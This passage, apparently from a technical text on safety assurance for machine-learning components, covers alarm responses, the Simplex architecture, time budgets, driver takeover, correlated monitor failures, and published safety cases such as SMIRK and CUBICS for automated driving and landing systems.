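Engineers can produce errors faster by degrading images, as Vardal and colleagues did, but the results then apply only to the kinds of degradation tested. In the runway study, the input monitor caught all of the several thousand errors under Gaussian noise but missed most of the errors under frosted blur. An engineer who had tested it only with Gaussian noise would have had no warning of those misses.

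## Responding to alarms and arguing that the system is safe

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer. Engineers therefore have to design the response together with the monitor and make sure the system can complete the response before harm occurs.

One option is to switch to a simpler controller. A car with an unreliable sign reader can fall back on ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead without reading signs. Another is a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which takes the vehicle to the least dangerous state it can reach. This often means stopping at the roadside, but stopping on a level crossing would be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

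The system can also hand control to a person. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight. The car measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it falls below a set threshold. This works better at dusk than at the entrance to a tunnel, where the light drops suddenly and the driver has little time to take over.

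If the change is slow, the operator can withdraw the model and retrain it. A hospital might have its radiologists read every scan unassisted in the meantime. The new version can first run in shadow mode, processing real inputs without controlling anything.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often use a Simplex architecture to switch between controllers. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor transfers control to a simple, safe controller when it detects danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. The switching rule depends on the system, so engineers must design a new one for each use.

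The safe controller can do less than the learned one, and often it only brings the machine to a halt. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safe controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its safe controller responds by braking. The car needs 64 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can slow by 7 metres per second every second, and 113 metres on a wet road, where it can slow by only 4. If engineers have verified the controller only for the wet road, the monitor has to intervene 113 metres before an obstacle even when the road is dry, and many of its interventions will be unnecessary.

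A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring a system back to its target. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculate this region during operation for the current context and switch among several safe controllers. This allows the learned controller to remain in use over a wider range of conditions. They report that their path-following system remained safe when they injected faults, and when the high-performance controller was a network trained to imitate another controller.

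A system without a verified safe controller can instead repeatedly simulate its backup manoeuvre in advance and keep the latest trajectory found to be safe, so that it can revert to that trajectory at any time.

All these designs assume that the monitor has accurate information about the state of the machine and its surroundings. If the monitor gets the distance to an obstacle from the same camera network that it is supposed to guard, it will also miss any pedestrian that the network misses.

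### The time budget

The time to collect data, raise the alarm and complete the response must be shorter than the time until harm occurs. For the car at 30 metres a second on a dry road, the main items are:

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Take one image, at ten a second | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Collect a batch of 120 frames, at 30 a second | 4 s | 120 m |
| Brake to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |

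Suppose a person steps into the road 100 metres ahead and the network misses them. A monitor that checks every image could stop the car after 67 metres. With the 4-second batch that Farhad and colleagues chose, the car would reach the person before the batch was complete. Even an obstacle 184 metres away would leave no margin. If the problem began halfway through a batch, the alarm might not come until the next one.

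This delay makes batch monitoring too slow to protect against a pedestrian who steps out, a load that falls from a lorry, a car that cuts in, or the first seconds in a fog bank. It is fast enough for a lens that slowly gets dirty or rain that sets in over several kilometres.

Slowing down makes the budget much easier to meet. At 10 metres a second, the car travels 40 metres while collecting the same batch and needs only 7 metres to stop. An early, uncertain warning can therefore be a good reason to slow down, since a false alarm would delay the trip only slightly.

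### Handing over to people

Handing control to the driver usually takes longer than braking, and the time varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel between 57 and 771 metres. Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, but a car that relies on them still needs to slow down or stop by itself if they don't respond.

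People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. In a 2013 safety alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited an estimate that 85 to 99 percent of medical device alarms require no clinical action. Over three and a half years, it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of which ended in death. The same problem could easily occur in a car. If a monitor raises one false alarm an hour and a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours, the driver will experience about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

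The absence of an alarm can also mislead people. Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. A driver who has learned that the car warns of poor visibility may pay less attention when it gives no warning.

### When the system cannot stop

An aircraft on final approach can't pull over and stop as a car can on the hard shoulder. At 70 metres a second on the usual three-degree path, it descends about 3.7 metres every second, so from a height of 60 metres it touches down in about 16 seconds. Collecting a 4-second batch would take a quarter of that time.

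The usual way to abandon a landing is a go-around, in which the pilot adds power, climbs away and tries again. This uses fuel and carries its own risks, and the aircraft has to land eventually. The fallback for a camera-based landing system must therefore include another way to find the runway, such as radio guidance, satellite navigation or a pilot who can see it.

The switching rule also needs to tolerate brief rejections. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the monitors rejected so many ordinary images that the aircraft would almost never land if every rejection caused a go-around. Engineers could let the system continue for a second or two using its last accepted position and its motion sensors, and abandon the approach only if the rejections persist. But the longer the system waits, the less height the aircraft has left for a go-around.

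A badly chosen response to an alarm can make the system more dangerous than it would be without a monitor. Guerin and colleagues account for this in the general form of their safety gain, which ranges from −1 to 1 if engineers rate the severity of threats from 0 to 1. A monitor that often turned normal landings into late go-arounds could have a negative safety gain.

### Whether a monitor allows a less reliable model

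Hawkins and colleagues note that redundant components that are not learned may reduce how much engineers have to prove about the learned one. The same argument may not extend to every monitor. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses one failure in 100, the argument would imply that only one case in 100,000 is an undetected failure.

The correct formula is

P(undetected failure) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses the failure, given that the model has failed).

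The second factor must reflect the failures that occur in use. Suppose engineers measure a miss rate of 1 percent on failures they produced by blurring images. In use, some failures occur in hard cases, such as a person in dark clothes at night, and the monitor misses all of these. The table shows the result if it still misses 1 percent of the others.

| Share of model failures in hard cases | Undetected failures |
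|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 9,200 |
| 50 percent | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 1,000 |

A weakness shared by the model and its monitor that accounts for only a tenth of the model's failures makes undetected failures almost 11 times as common as they would be if the two failed independently. If the monitor fails whenever the model does, it adds nothing. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of redundant software also applies here.

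Splitting the safety claim into one about how often the model fails and one about how often the monitor misses a failure also saves little testing when engineers rely on natural inputs. If the model fails once in 1,000 cases, they need about 300,000 inputs to collect the 299 failures for testing the monitor. Testing the whole system directly for a rate of one undetected failure in 100,000 takes about the same number. Artificial failures are quicker to collect, but the monitor may not catch natural ones equally well.

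Training the model and the monitor on the same data makes their failures likely to be dependent. If annotators overlooked people in dark clothes, the model learns to ignore them and the monitor stores those images as normal. The two may also share a network's features, and if those features don't represent something, neither component can respond to it. For example, the runway study's model-behaviour monitor detected a much smaller share of errors under large noise, when the network failed most often. But a gap in the data can also have the opposite effect. If the training images contain no snow, the model may fail in snow, but an input monitor has a good chance of detecting it.

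Repeating the same check helps little when its errors tend to occur together. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right on 80 percent of frames and takes a majority vote over several. If its errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be right 94 percent of the time. But if the detector misses a pedestrian because of a patterned coat, it will probably miss the same person in all five.

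*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about redundant computers, which remain vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead. Radar works when it is too dark for a camera, and a hand-written rule about the size of pedestrians does not depend on labelled images. These measures reduce the dependence between components but do not remove it, because heavy rain can affect several sensors and the same engineers may overlook a situation in every component.

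The effect of adding a second check also depends on how the system combines the two. If a car brakes when either the radar or the camera detects a person, the second sensor reduces missed pedestrians but adds unnecessary braking. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

### The safety case for a pedestrian braking system

A safety case has to connect these decisions to evidence. AMLAS, a method by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, does this for a learned component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers break a claim into smaller claims until they can support every one with a document, such as a test report. In the last stage, they must argue that the system will detect any predicted error that could violate a safety requirement. They must also argue separately that the response to such an error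 is acceptable, so the argument is incomplete if a good detector has no adequate fallback.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They limited its domain to rural roads in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

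SMIRK works in steps:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than 4 seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check agrees, the car brakes as hard as it can.

If the autoencoder rejects the image, the car does not brake automatically and the driver stays in control. The monitor therefore protects against braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could easily brake if the system missed a pedestrian, but could do almost nothing about a sudden unnecessary stop.

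They trained the network on three simulated adults and used other figures for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker. Cubes and pyramids served as objects that should not cause braking. The table shows the results for verification images within 80 metres.

| | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 |
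| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| False positives per 100 images (limit 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false positives. Adding the autoencoder brought the system well within that limit, but it then missed 14 times as many pedestrians. The share it missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent, still below the permitted 7 percent.

In the detailed results, all 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the road worker, whom the network alone had missed in only 54 images. None of the three adults in the training data wore work clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar, even though the network recognised him. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK continues to reject it, so one such mistake could cancel automatic braking for the rest of the encounter.

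The safety case also uses two different limits. The written requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3 percent. With the autoencoder, the system did so in 2.3 percent of sequences, so it passes only under the looser limit. The network alone did so in 0.13 percent and would have passed under either.

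In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes. Only four of the 25 encounters involved the road worker, too few to reveal a problem that affected about 4 percent of the images of him.

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within 10 metres. The simulator also contained almost nothing that could be mistaken for a person unless they added it, so the results are little evidence of how SMIRK would handle bins, statues or animals. The fallback depends on an attentive driver, which would make the same design hard to defend in a driverless car, and SMIRK does not warn the driver when it rejects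 an image.

### Updating the argument during operation

The evidence in a safety case can go out of date after deployment. AMLAS requires engineers to show that the component continues to meet its requirements in use, but refers them to other guidance on how to do this. Researchers have proposed ways to update both the estimate of immediate risk and the long-term evidence.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* feeds SafeML's alarms into a Bayesian network to assess immediate risk in a simulated convoy of vehicles that read speed-limit signs. The risk model has six possible states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component. Without the alarms, "fully safe" could still be the most likely state after the classifier had misread a sign. Adding the alarms made the critical state the most likely in all eight cases that SafeML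 flagged, and the recommended response was to fall back on simpler cruise control.

This shows that an alarm can change a system's behaviour through a wider risk model. But the paper lists only ten cases with SafeML in place, and two of the eight alarms were false. The resulting probabilities also depend on the numbers built into the model and were not compared with real accident rates in the experiment.

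For long-term evidence, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate of the component's reliability in each. With a uniform prior, the estimate after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the system assigns an 80 percent probability to rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. They then average the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs, to get an overall reliability figure for the safety case.

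In an artificial test with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set. However, the situation was always known, so the test did not evaluate the method for dividing uncertain evidence.

They then applied CUBICS to a detector on 10,000 real road images. The table shows how many of the people in these images the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
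|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65 percent |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65 percent |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58 percent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25 percent |

The overall figure doesn't show how poor the result is in fog. The estimate of 25 percent is rough because it is based on only 22 people, but a detector that found 65 percent of people would find five or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 trials. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be, since several of the 22 people may be in the same few images. Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers collect more data in such conditions or exclude those conditions from the domain.

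CUBICS has not yet combined the evidence for several components or included runtime monitors. It also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old results as much weight as new ones, so years of good data could hide a recent decline. As with the runway approaches, each added condition multiplies the number of combinations, so most would have little or no data. A situation missing from the list would have no estimate.

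Such methods are still far from routine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers put safety, fairness and similar principles into practice in deployed machine learning. It found that existing mechanisms rarely connect signals from operation with the evidence used to show compliance, and few studies had evaluated them in realistic production settings. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.
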